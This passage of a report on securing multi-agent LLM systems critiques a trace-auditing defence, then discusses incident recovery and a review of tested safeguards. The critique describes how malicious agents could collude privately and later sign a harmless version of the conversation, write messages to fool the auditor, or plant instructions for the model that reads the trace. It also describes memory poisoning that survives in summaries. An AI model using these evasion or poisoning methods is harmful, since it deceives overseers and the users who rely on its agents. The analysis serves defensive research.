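Laws and colleagues report that their defence included the malicious agent among its suspects in 98% of attacks (its recall), averaged over 13 types. Four of those types altered the trace and triggered a cryptographic alarm, which always left two suspects. Precision is 83% if each of those cases counts as half right.

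The language model handled the other nine types and named the right agent about 97% of the time. It did worst on agents that gave false intermediate results (83%) and agents that always delegated to the least capable agent (92%). Its success depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt adapted from earlier work on finding ordinary errors, it identified only 14% of the agents that stole another agent's memories. The team's own prompt raised that to 100%, apparently in part because it mentioned memory theft as a possible goal.

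The most serious problem is the prompt, which states that "exactly one agent in the conversation is an adversary" and instructs the model to "decide on one agent anyway" if none looks malicious. A model that follows these instructions will accuse an honest agent every time it reads a trace with no adversary. The paper reports no test on such traces, so the 98% figure doesn't measure false accusations.

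The researchers argue that a user would call the auditor only after something had gone wrong. But honest agents also make mistakes, and their system on gpt-6.1-sol gave a wrong answer in 9 of 100 runs without any attack. Suppose the firm runs 10,000 similar tasks, and a malicious agent spoils 100 of them. About 890 of the other 9,900 answers would be wrong through honest error. If the firm audited all 990 or so wrong answers, the auditor would name an agent each time but would be correct in only about 98 cases, so about nine in ten accusations would be false.

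The auditor could still be useful for investigating a known attack. For routine use, it would need the option to flag no component, and researchers would have to measure how often it chose that option correctly.

The security proofs also assume that users are honest. If an attacker steals the employee's private key and signs a harmful request, the agents can carry it out and produce a flawless trace. The proofs further assume that malicious agents don't collude. If one attacker controlled both the payments agent and the coding agent, the two could exchange instructions privately and later sign a harmless version of the conversation. No honest agent would have seen the original. This assumption is doubtful for agents that share a vendor or a model, given how many of OpenAI's agents worked together in July.

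The tests also used attacks recorded on the undefended system, so none of the malicious agents was trying to fool the auditor. An attacker who knew about the trace would avoid altering signed messages and could write its own messages to fool the auditor. It might also plant instructions for the language model that reads them.

### Repairing the system

Suppose the firm learns that its price-comparison skill has been malicious for two weeks. Deleting the skill stops it from issuing new instructions, but it may already have stolen passwords, changed settings or left instructions in the research agent's memory.

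*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends cutting off access before looking for the cause. For the firm, its advice would mean something like this:

1. Revoke the agents' credentials, block outgoing connections and make the shared documents read-only.
2. Save the logs and record hashes of the models, skills, settings and memories, so that the cleanup doesn't destroy evidence.
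3. Replace every password and key that the skill could have read, including any in files the research agent opened.
4. Repair or replace what the skill changed, and test the agents on harmless tasks that would reveal the old behaviour.
5. Return access gradually, starting with the permissions that could do the least harm.

The firm also needs a backup that its agents can't reach, since an attacker with the agents' access may try to delete the backups first.

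Memory is probably the hardest part to clean. The research agent may have saved a false note that supplier C is reliable, and the coordinator may have copied it into a summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that poisoned content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies after someone deletes the original. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing everything derived from a bad record before deleting it. But investigators can clean only the copies they find, so a cleanup reported as complete may still have missed some.

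The right repair also depends on where the bad information came from. *PropGuard* (2026) discards a malicious agent's answer and generates a new one from the original task. If the agent's memory was poisoned, PropGuard removes the planted passages before generating the new answer. It also discards bad data returned by a tool and may call the tool again. These steps can repair an answer, but they can't reverse a payment or recover a stolen document.

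The firm also has to tell others. The payments vendor may have acted on false instructions, customers may need to replace exposed keys, and the registry can't withdraw a skill nobody has reported. Delays matter because they can't protect themselves until they know. Cloudflare heard about the Drift breach six days after the attacker exported its support tickets.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

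Truong-Le and colleagues, whose review covers 98 sources up to July 2026, sorted 452 safeguards by purpose:

| Purpose | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect an attack | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correct what the attacker changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery | 2 | 0.4% |

The figure of two depends partly on how the review defines recovery. It counts memory cleanup and replacing a bad agent as correction, and reserves recovery for measures such as revocation, notification and incident response. Combining the two categories gives 16 safeguards, still under 4% of the total. The two people who classified the safeguards by purpose agreed only 69% of the time before they settled their differences, so the counts for small categories are especially uncertain.

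The sources report tests of only 278 of the 660 pairs of safeguard and attack. Protection was strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard addressed the attack's main mechanism and left the attack little chance of success under the conditions tested. Many of the tests were run by researchers introducing a new attack, who have a reason to show that it beats existing defences, so the safeguards may look weaker than they are. Researchers who propose a defence have the opposite incentive.

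These counts cover published research and don't measure which defenses companies use or how often attacks on those companies succeed. Many firms already replace stolen passwords and keep offline backups, and these measures work even without research on agents. Cleaning an agent's memory is newer, and a firm that has to do it after a real attack will find little tested advice.
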